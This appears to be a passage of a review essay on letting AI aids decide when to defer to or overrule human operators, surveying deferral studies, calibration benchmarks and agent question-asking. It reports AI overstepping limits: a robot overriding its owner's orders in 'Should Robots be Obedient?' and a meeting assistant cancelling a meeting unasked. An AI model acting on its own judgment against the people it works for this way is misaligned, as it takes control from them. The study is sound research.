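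All participants judged the same 20 cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was wrong on six. The reduction in over-reliance therefore rests on only six profiles, however many people judged them, and this limits how far the results generalise. The experiment also had no group that got the same interventions at random moments, as Fukuchi and Yamada's did. Asking people to think first, or sometimes hiding the AI's answer, might reduce over-reliance even without a good estimate of whether the person or the AI is better. People didn't reject more of the AI's right answers, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

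Some participants didn't use the estimates. In the direct-display group, 19 people reported following whichever party had the higher estimate, but 15 ignored the numbers, and 14 doubted that a program could measure their ability, including one who called the estimate just a guess.

This raises the question of how an aid would have done if it had made the choice itself. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, but their figures allow a rough calculation. People working alone gave the right answer in about 80% of the cases where the AI was right, so both were right on about 56% of all cases. Exactly one of them was right on about 30%. If the higher estimate identified the right one in 76.4% of those, as it did in the check with 30 people, an aid that always followed it would score

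$$0.56 + 0.764 \times 0.30 \approx 0.79$$

That is two points above the best group. The cruder rule based only on the AI's confidence would score about 76%, as much as the people who had the estimates and four points more than the people who saw the same confidence and decided for themselves. These numbers combine two different groups of participants, so a two-point gap means little. But people do seem to have lost much of the benefit of the AI's confidence when they had to apply it themselves.

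### Judging answers or judging choices

Ma and colleagues estimate how well someone would do without help. The operator's reliance decision is a different matter, because he makes it after he has seen both answers. Of the models covered so far, only the 2007 metareliance rule keeps score of those decisions:

| Method | What it estimates about the person | Varies by case? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance rule (2007) | How often his predictions are right | No |
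| Metareliance rule (2007) | How often his reliance decisions are right | No |
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues | Whether he will succeed at a task | By type of task |
| Learning to defer | Whether his answer will be right | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether his unaided answer would be right | Yes |
| Li and colleagues; Fukuchi and Yamada | Which reliance decision he will make | Yes |

The last row comes close, but a prediction that someone will follow the AI is not a judgment of whether he should.

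The difference can change who should decide. Suppose that on some kind of case the operator's own prediction is right 60% of the time, the aid's is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A deferral rule would compare these two rates and have the aid decide. But both are right on 42% of these cases, and exactly one is right on 46%. If the operator sees both answers and picks the right one in 80% of the cases where only one is right, his final answer is right $0.42 + 0.8 \times 0.46 \approx 79\%$ of the time. That is higher than the aid's 70%, so the aid should let his choice stand. If he picks no better than a coin toss, his final answer is right 65% of the time, and the aid should overrule him.

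Mozannar and Sontag's method could learn this distinction without changing the mathematics. Their loss requires only a record of whether the person was right, and that record could use his final answers, given after seeing the aid's answers, instead of his unaided ones. Deferring would then mean letting his reliance decision stand, and its score would depend on the case. This would be the kind of metareliance rule the 2007 team hoped for, which could identify when the operator chooses well.

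Such an aid would have more information than an ordinary deferral model. A deferral model must decide before the person answers, because its purpose is to spare him the cases where he isn't needed. It therefore receives his answers only on the cases it passes to him and can't detect whether he has improved on the others. A metareliance aid receives his prediction and his choice on every trial and can use both as part of $x$. However, the operator has to do the whole task every time, even when the aid overrules him.

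## Experiments in which the machine decides who decides

Experiments with people have mostly tested a simpler arrangement than metareliance. Either the person or the machine assigns each case to one of them, and nobody overrules an answer that the other has already given. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared the two directions. (They published the paper in 2022, after adding further experiments.)

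The task was to label 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, with ten possible labels for each. The AI was an image classifier trained on millions of such photographs. In the first experiment, 449 people recruited online worked in three groups. One group labelled everything alone. People in the second group could press a button to hand an image to the AI, and they knew its overall accuracy but never saw its answers. People in the third group also labelled every image, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI had kept the images it was sure about and handed the rest to the person. This part was therefore a replay, like the 2007 test.

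The AI used only its own confidence to decide, handing an image to the person if that confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone. It did not estimate how accurate the individual was or how hard a given image was for people. The researchers later repeated the experiment with low-resolution versions of the images and 298 new people.

| Who labels the images | Original images | Low-resolution images |
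|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 77.0% | 54% |
| People alone | 71.7% | 48% |
| People can hand images to the AI | 74.0% | 51% |
| AI can hand images to people | 87.0% | 63% |

The team beat its better member only when the AI chose who would decide. Only three of the 146 people in the third group would have made the team do worse than the AI alone. The 63% for low-resolution images comes from the best threshold in hindsight, but with any threshold below 95%, the team would still have beaten both the AI and the people.

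With the original images, an allocator that always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have reached 89.9%. The AI's simple rule therefore gained about 10 of the 13 percentage points available, whereas the 2007 metareliance rule gained less than 2% of its possible improvement. This is probably mainly because the classifier had a confidence score for each image, while the 2007 aid had only averages. It also helped that people were good at the images that were hard for the AI, unlike the faint images in the earlier deferral example.

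The comparison may favor the people, because they chose among ten labels while the AI appears to have chosen among all 1,000 it was trained on. Restricting the AI to the same ten would probably have made it more accurate and left less for people to add.

### Why people assigned images badly

Fügener and colleagues argue that people lack metaknowledge, meaning they can't tell what they know from what they don't. Participants handed over harder images more often than easier ones, but only among images that at least 70% of people could label.

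A second experiment, with 453 people, tested two other explanations: that people don't know a good rule for handing over images, and that they don't want to hand them over. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group got no advice, one was advised to hand over every image rated below 4, and in the last group a program handed over those images automatically.

| Group | Images handed over | Right answers |
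|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advised | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Advice more than doubled how often people used the AI, so they weren't firmly opposed to it. But even with the automatic rule, the team only did as well as the AI alone.

People did know something about their own ability. In the group without advice, the answers they kept were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time as certainty rose from 1 to 4. If the automatic group had also been right on 87% of the images they kept, and the AI had been right on its usual 77% of the rest, the team would have scored

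$$0.665 \times 0.87 + 0.335 \times 0.77 \approx 0.84$$

It scored 77.5%, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Fügener and colleagues suspect that some people overstated their certainty to avoid handing images to the AI. The AI was also probably weaker than usual on the images people were unsure about. If so, self-knowledge is only part of the problem, because people who know exactly when they are guessing still have to know whether the AI would do better.

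Their claim that people were not reluctant to use the AI looks weaker after a third experiment, in which some participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. The feedback made no significant difference. People handed over about 12% of the images with or without it, and the median participant handed over one in 100. They scored around 54%, but would have scored 77% by handing over every image. The researchers link the low scores to a general decline in the quality of online participants during the pandemic. But careless participants could have saved effort by handing images over, so carelessness doesn't explain why people did it so little.

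In the first experiment, the AI and the people also had different information when assigning images. The AI had a precise score for every image and a threshold based on people's accuracy, while people had their own impressions and one overall figure for the AI. People might have assigned images better if they had seen the AI's confidence in each.

### Estimating the person's chances on each image

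In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) trained one network to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories and a second to predict whether a person would classify a given photograph correctly. The second network learned from one recorded human answer per image, so it estimated the accuracy of people in general rather than that of the person using the system. The system passed an image to the person when the second network's confidence was higher than the first's.

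The 196 participants each classified 20 images. One group got images that the system had selected for people and knew about the selection. Another got images selected in the same way but wasn't told. A control group got images chosen at random.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| AI, all images | 75.8% |
| People, random images | 67.1% |
| AI, images selected for people | 60% |
| People, selected images, told | 84.5% |
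| People, selected images, not told | 83.7% |
| Team | 80.0% |

The team beat its better member by about four points. The figures also show how much of the work the machine handed over. If this share is $x$, the team's gain over the AI alone is $x$ times the gap between people and the AI on those images:

$$x\,(0.845 - 0.600) = 0.800 - 0.758, \quad \text{so } x \approx 0.17$$

People therefore had to handle only about one image in six. On the images the AI kept, people would have been right roughly 64% of the time, compared with 79% for the AI, so the system divided the work sensibly.

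Hemmer and colleagues' conclusion that AI delegation improves people's performance is misleading, because the experiment provides no evidence that anyone became better at the task. The AI selected images for them that people find easier, and the group that didn't know about the selection did just as well. The improvement is in the team's score and comes from the division of labour.

The experiment had no group in which people did the assigning and no version of the machine that used only its own confidence, so we can't tell whether predicting people's errors was worth the effort. Fügener's AI achieved a larger gain without such predictions, but with different images and a different classifier.

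### How often teams beat their better member

Few experiments let the machine assign the cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

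Results varied widely around that average. The team scored higher than its better member in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that involved decisions and measured accuracy. Many of these differences could be due to chance, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how often teams reach complementarity. The average also rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, though the 2023 figure was not significantly different from zero. A later reanalysis of six clinical settings, described earlier, found no case in which assisted clinicians beat the model alone.

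When people working alone did better than the AI, the combination of the two beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They point to two tasks that used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

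| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Some of this pattern would appear even if everyone chose equally well. If errors were independent and people picked the right answer in 65% of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right, they would finish about two points below the AI on the reviews and one point above their own unaided score on the birds. The actual differences are much larger. Again assuming independent errors, people picked the right answer in about 60% of such cases for reviews and 86% for birds, so the bird group probably chose better. Being able to check the picture again may help, as with the distorted photographs described earlier.

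Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their combined result was slightly positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which says very little. The three also have little in common. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the result was worse than summaries people wrote alone. The only one in which a machine assigned whole cases is Hemmer's. (The meta-analysis gives that team's accuracy as 84%, which is close to what people scored on the selected images. The team's figure is 80%.)

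So the meta-analysis is good evidence that when the machine is better than the person, letting the person make the final decision often gives worse results than using the machine alone. It provides almost no evidence about whether machines are better than people at choosing who decides, because hardly anyone had tested this.

### Language models as allocators

Recent studies have begun to test how well language models assign work without special training. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), four models chose between acting themselves and involving a human partner. The experiment varied the relative lengths of the model's and the human's routes. Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT 5.6 Sol always acted themselves when their own route was shorter or the routes were equal. When the human's route was shorter, they involved the human in 82.5% of first decisions, and a third model, Command A+, did so in 77.5%.

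These models responded to a difference in the situation, which is easier than judging how reliable a particular person is. They were also close to perfect when working alone, so a team could complete few additional tasks. The models that were stronger alone were more selective about involving people, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

Perhaps an allocator should consider more than accuracy. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager assigning projects to a human or an AI worker. The manager knew how accurate each worker would be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with other work. The projects were hypothetical, so the study can't show how such teams would perform.

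People were willing to give up some accuracy for enjoyment. On average, they valued one point of accuracy as much as about 3.5 points of enjoyment, on a scale that went up to 100. When the researchers specified the stakes, the figure was 3.0 for unimportant projects and 6.1 for important ones. This preference acts as the cost $c$ in the deferral rule. If the person would enjoy a project 30 points less than his other work, a manager with the average participant's preferences would give it to him only if he is about 10 points more accurate than the AI for an unimportant project, or about 5 points for an important one.

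Language models changed their choices with the stakes much more than people did. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did when stakes were low, and 19 gave it less when stakes were high. At high stakes, 11 models weighted accuracy so heavily that enjoyment could hardly affect the choice. Two companies that use different models to assign work could therefore give their staff quite different tasks, even if both models had the same information about everyone's ability.

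### How people respond to being assigned cases

Hemmer's participants were more satisfied when the machine chose their images. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.65 among those who knew about the selection, 3.62 among those who didn't, and 3.35 in the control group. People who got selected images were also more confident in their ability to do the task, at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6 in the control group.

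Hemmer and colleagues argue that this confidence caused the better performance and greater satisfaction. But they measured it after participants had classified all 20 images, so it could equally have resulted from doing well. The simplest explanation is that people enjoy a task more when they can see what is in the pictures. Satisfaction might fall if a machine kept the easy cases and left people with those that nobody can do well. Fügener and colleagues suggest instead that people might find difficult images more interesting than routine ones, but they didn't test this.

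The operators in the drone experiment disliked losing decisions to the aid. Hemmer's participants never lost a decision this way, because the machine had already removed the images it would handle itself. This could explain the different reactions, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

People may also mind a machine that takes too much initiative. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, found lower job satisfaction when the AI was more proactive, but only when it was also highly competent. A capable system that keeps stepping in may leave people feeling they have little to do. If so, allocating decisions better could improve results but make the work less satisfying.

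*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in what they had produced (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with their use of AI, but their work was no more valid or complete. Judging by its significance levels, the study had only about 20 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect on quality.

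Assigning cases can change people's accuracy as well as their mood. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people classified smooth galaxies correctly 79% of the time when these made up a tenth of their images, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up nine tenths. Participants got no feedback, though it might have helped them notice how uneven the mix was.

Standard deferral methods send people an uneven mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues trained three such methods on chest X-rays, with one class making up about 3% of the training images. When the methods passed on around a tenth of all cases, they passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare class. A machine's estimate of how well a person performs may therefore become wrong because of the cases it sends them. In Hemmer's experiment, a ten-point drop in people's accuracy on the selected images would have reduced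 the team's four-point gain by 1.7 points.

There is much less evidence on skill and responsibility. Participants worked for about an hour in Fügener's experiments and ten minutes in Hemmer's, which is far too short to show whether people lose a skill when a machine keeps most of the cases. They also had only a small payment at stake. In *Task delegation from AI to humans*, Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) used a literature review and interviews to study the subject. They applied principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another. They identify sources of tension that arise only when an AI delegates to a person, and argue that the usual remedies are not enough, but they did not measure how often these tensions occur.

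### Telling people how far the machine trusts them

An aid that assigns work according to its trust in people could tell them how much it trusts them. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 120 people in a simulated rescue mission. Each participant had ten minutes to find six injured victims and bring them to safety with the help of a virtual robot. Some obstacles and victims required the participant and the robot to work together.

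The robot rated the participant's competence and willingness separately for searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. Every relevant action raised or lowered a rating by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the action was. For example, giving a false location for a critically injured victim lowered both ratings by 0.4. The robot acted on these ratings, so if it didn't trust someone to remove obstacles, it cleared stones alone instead of waiting for help.

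One group got only ordinary messages about the mission. Four groups also got explanations of the robot's trust, as text or as charts with text, either throughout or at intervals. Another group saw a bar chart of the robot's trust with no explanation.

All four groups with explanations trusted the robot more than the first group did, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7. They were also more satisfied, at 4.3 to 4.5 compared with 3.8. The group with the unexplained chart didn't differ significantly on either measure from the first group or from the four groups with explanations. The experiment therefore supports explaining the robot's trust over saying nothing about it, but doesn't establish that an explanation works better than a chart.

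The robot's ratings of people's competence also rose, from 0.66 in the first group to about 0.8 in three of the others, including the one with the unexplained chart. People may have become better teammates, or they may have learned what raised the robot's trust, which also went up when they announced which area they would search or asked for help with an obstacle. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that some people used the information to guide their behavior. The groups did not differ significantly in how often people took on the tasks the robot suggested.

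The robot's trust in participants was high in every group, probably because the mission gave them little reason to behave badly, so it had mostly favorable assessments to report. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react when a machine tells them that it distrusts them. Most participants were young and had a background in computer science, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. A professional may react very differently to hearing that an aid has stopped passing him difficult cases.

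In the 2026 dissertation, Centeio Jorge warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm individuals or undermine their autonomy, and considers the risk especially pressing in defence. A mistakenly low rating could also be hard to correct, because an aid that assigns the cases would give that operator few of them and so collect little evidence about their work.

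## When the aid misjudges its own reliability

The main objection to letting an aid choose is that it may overestimate itself and overrule an operator who is more reliable. Its reliability estimates can be wrong because they are based on too little feedback or a biased sample, because conditions have since changed, or because it uses a stated confidence that doesn't match its accuracy.

### Feedback lost through the aid's own choices

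Unlike the 2007 aid, an aid that reduces the operator's workload gets his answers only on the cases it passes to him, so its estimate of his reliability can stay outdated.

Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and its operator 50%. Both answer the first 20 trials of a 100-trial session, and the aid gets 14 right and the operator 10. With the 2007 starting values, the aid's trust in itself is then 15/23 = 0.65 and its trust in the operator is 11/23 = 0.48, so it stops consulting the operator. The operator keeps watching which buttons light up, works out the pattern, and could now be right 90% of the time.

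| What the aid does in the remaining 80 trials | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Never consults him again | 56 |
| Keeps collecting his predictions and follows whoever leads | about 68 |
| Follows him from the start | 72 |

If the aid kept collecting the operator's predictions, he would average 0.2 more right answers per trial than the aid and make up his deficit of four in about 20 trials. If it doesn't collect them, its estimate of his reliability stays at 0.48. Discounting old trials doesn't change that estimate, because it shrinks his successes and failures by the same factor.

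An aid that overrates the operator corrects its estimate, because it keeps giving him cases and recording his mistakes. Underrating him lasts, because the aid stops giving him the cases that would sho​w it was wrong, and a little bad luck can be enough to cause this. If the operator is right 80% of the time and the aid 70%, with independent errors, he will have fewer correct answers than the aid after ten trials about 22% of the time. An aid that chose between them at that point would exclude the operator even though he is more accurate.

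Outcomes can go missing too. Imagine a ship's crew that inspects a radar contact only if the aid classifies it as hostile:

| Disagreement | Cases | Aid right | Operator right | Crew inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid "hostile", operator "harmless" | 10 | 7 | 3 | yes |
| Aid "harmless", operator "hostile" | 10 | 2 | 8 | no |

The operator is right in 11 of the 20 disagreements, but the record contains only the ten inspected contacts. Of those, the aid is right in seven and the operator in three. The operator does best at catching threats that the aid misses, but the record includes none of these catches.

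### Changed conditions

Even a complete record can mislead an aid when its accuracy changes. Suppose that over 100 trials an aid has been right 90% of the time and its operator 80%, which gives the aid a lead of about ten right answers. If ice on a sensor then cuts the aid's accuracy to 50%, its lead shrinks by about 0.3 per trial. The aid therefore keeps overruling the operator for about 33 trials, and gets about ten fewer answers right than if it had relied on the operator. After 1,000 good trials, both the lead and the loss would be about 100. Discounting older trials limits the loss. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the lead averages at most ten, and the aid switches to the operator after about 29 trials, however long it has worked well.

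A confidence score for each case could respond before any results arrive if it dropped as soon as the sensor readings became unusual. The score would have to track accuracy.

### How well language models judge their own answers

A confidence score should be calibrated, and it should also rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

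The two can come far apart. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then had it try. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
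|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve 62% of the problems, but it solved 10%. Solving nine open conjectures is impressive, but an aid that took these estimates literally would keep many cases it should pass to the operator. The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71, though this figure rests on only nine successes. The model picked the problems with the highest estimated chances, which probably widened the gap because it also selected the ones whose chances were most overestimated.

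Language models are overconfident about programming as well as research mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. All the models overestimated themselves, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. The researchers then offered each model a series of nine tasks, about half of which it could do. The model could accept or decline each task, and it earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the tasks, and its profit rose. GPT 4.1 went on accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. Both models chose sensibly given their own estimates, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

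More work on a task didn't reliably improve the models' self-assessment either. During longer programming jobs, the Claude Sonnet models in the study became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the best models scored 0.103. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% every time. That comparison is less damning than it looks, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. No calibrated model can expect a worse score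 than that, however, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration.

Two biases in language models' confidence are especially bad for an aid that chooses whom to rely on. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. An aid with this bias would tend to keep difficult cases and hand simple ones to the operator. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. Hiding who gave which answer might reduce this bias when an aid compares its prediction with the operator's.

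On some tasks, an aid's more confident answers aren't even more likely to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged writers' ages from their text. For three of them, higher confidence went with lower accuracy, so sending their least confident answers to a person would have sent the ones more likely to be right. This is one narrow task, but it is a reason to check an aid's confidence on the job it will do. Picking the most accurate model doesn't replace that check. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

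### Whether agents ask when they should

An AI agent working through a task faces a similar choice when it lacks information: it can ask a person or guess. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents could get these facts only by asking specific questions. The figures below are the share of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

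| | All facts given | Agent has to ask | Missing facts it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database tasks | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, database tasks | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software tasks | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, software tasks | 67% | 1% | 27% |

Models have improved a great deal since. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GPT 5.4 scores 9.67, GPT 6 Astra 65.32, Claude Fable 5.2 77.33 and Muse Wonder 1.0 79.67. These scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 24% on both kinds of task in the original results and now scores 38.33, so a change in the test may explain part of the improvement. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

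The benchmark's instructions state that a knowledgeable person is available, and its tasks can't be completed without asking. When a guess can succeed, agents often guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave four models ambiguous requests to pick an item on a website. Of 78 successful runs, 69 reached the right item with the ambiguity unresolved, and only three did so after the user had cleared it up. A track record would count all 78 as successes and so overstate how well these agents understand requests.

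Agents can also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users rephrase tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements. Nine models asked 609 questions, and only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not fully restore its performance. An agent has to recognise what information it is missing, and requiring it to ask more often doesn't give it that ability.

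### When a robot gains by disobeying

So far the operator and the aid have shared a goal that both could check. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that has to infer what its owner wants from the owner's orders. In each round the owner orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's value to the owner is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and noise. The owner knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order. The probability that the owner orders action $a$ is proportional to $e^{R(a)/\beta}$, where $R(a)$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ means more erratic orders.

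The researchers define the *autonomy advantage* as the robot's expected gain over simply obeying:

$$\Delta = E[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{owner's order})]$$

They prove that $\Delta$ is never negative for a robot with a correct model that chooses the best action given all the orders so far. The robot can always obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Always obeying is the best policy only if the owner never makes mistakes. The more erratic the owner, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the robot learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what the owner wants.

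The proof depends on the model being correct. Suppose the owner cares about speed and noise, but the robot's model includes only speed. Most orders favour faster routes, so the robot learns that speed is valuable. One night the owner orders a slow, quiet route:

| | Speed | Noise | Value to the owner | Value in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route (ordered) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast route | 5 | −4 | 1 | 5 |

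The robot treats the order as a slip and takes the fast route, so its advantage in this round is 1 − 3 = −2. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Misjudging how erratic the owner is can be harmless, because a robot that uses the weights that make the past orders most probable acts the same way whatever $\beta$ it assumes.

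An aid faces the same danger if the operator uses information missing from its inputs, because the operator's good choices will look like errors. The button aid can detect this from results, but the robot never learns what its actions were worth to the owner. Milli and colleagues propose a check that uses only orders. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the robot has the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check reduced the harm from missing features without a lasting loss of performance for robots with a complete model.

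### Planning for an operator who doesn't answer

Deferring to the operator is useful only if the operator responds in time. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe software assistants that managed meetings for their research group. An early version asked its user what to do and waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied.

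They replaced the fixed limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*, planned sequences of who decides and for how long. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. A step marked D allows more time, for instance by postponing the meeting. The agent compares strategies by the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment and the growing harm from delay. It should take control back when waiting longer would do more harm than the human's better decision is likely to make up for.

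In this invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 points, and waiting subtracts 1 point in the first five minutes, 3 in the next five and 9 in the five after that. The reply rates match the group's average reply times of five minutes for users at their desks and an hour for users on a handheld device.

| User | Chance of a reply in five minutes | Value of agent's own decision | Expected gain from five more minutes | Best strategy |
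|---|---|---|---|---|
| At desk | 63% | 6 | 2.5 | H(5)A |
| At desk | 63% | 1 | 5.7 | H(10)A |
| On handheld | 8% | 6 | 0.3 | A |

A fixed five-minute limit suits only one of these cases. If the harm from delay grew steadily instead of accelerating, the comparison would give the same result every five minutes, so the agent should either wait indefinitely or not wait at all.

The method still needs an accurate estimate of what the agent's own decision is worth. If the agent values its decision at 9 points when it is really worth 1, waiting appears to gain only 0.6 points. The agent therefore decides at once and gets 1 point, when waiting under H(10)A would have earned about 6.7 on average.

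The assistants used such strategies for about six months in 2000, monitored nearly 700 meetings and did not repeat the earlier blunders. There was no comparison group, and the researchers were among the users. Some people adapted to the assistants by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) deals with several agents that share one person's attention. Once an agent has finished everything it can do alone, it should decide whether to search again or ask based on how many searches for the missing information have failed. An agent with more independent work left may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

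### Vetoes, consultation and margins

A veto lets the operator stop a choice that the aid wrongly rates as good. It improves results only if he is right more often than the aid on the cases he vetoes. In the 2007 test, the students had the final say on every trial and did worse than the aid alone would have done. An operator who vetoes every choice he disagrees with would bring back their errors. A veto is most useful when the operator has information the aid lacks.

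A veto also depends on the operator paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, a programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which is a good use of a veto. The data don't show how many errors people missed.

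Scerri and colleagues let users set vetoes in advance, for example by forbidding the assistant to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. These vetoes require no attention from the user at the time, but they cover only situations the user has foreseen.

The aid can address lost feedback by occasionally asking the operator about a random share of the cases it would otherwise keep. It needn't follow his answers, so consultation takes up only his time. The cases should be random because asking only about hard ones would make him look worse than he is. Consultation can be slow, though. In the earlier example, the operator needed about 20 trials to overturn the aid's lead. If the aid consulted him on one trial in ten and compared records only on those trials, he would need about 200. Consultation also can't repair the radar record, which doesn't show whether the contacts the aid called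 harmless really were. The crew would have to inspect some of those contacts as well.

With a margin, the aid overrules the operator only when its estimated lead exceeds some amount $m$. If it never overestimates its lead by more than $m$, it overrules him only when it really is better on average. But he also keeps some decisions the aid would have made better. In the earlier example, where the operator is right 80% of the time and the aid 70%, requiring a lead of at least three right answers after ten trials cuts the chance of shutting him out from 22% to about 3%. But if he were right only 50% of the time, the same rule would have about a 59% chance of leaving him in charge after ten trials.

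I'd usually accept that drawback early on, because while the operator stays in charge the aid keeps receiving his answers and can correct its estimate. But a margin can't make up for a badly inflated confidence score. The conjecture-solving model overestimated its success rate by 51 percentage points, and an aid with a margin that wide would almost never overrule anyone. It would do better to replace its stated confidence with its past success rate at that level of confidence.
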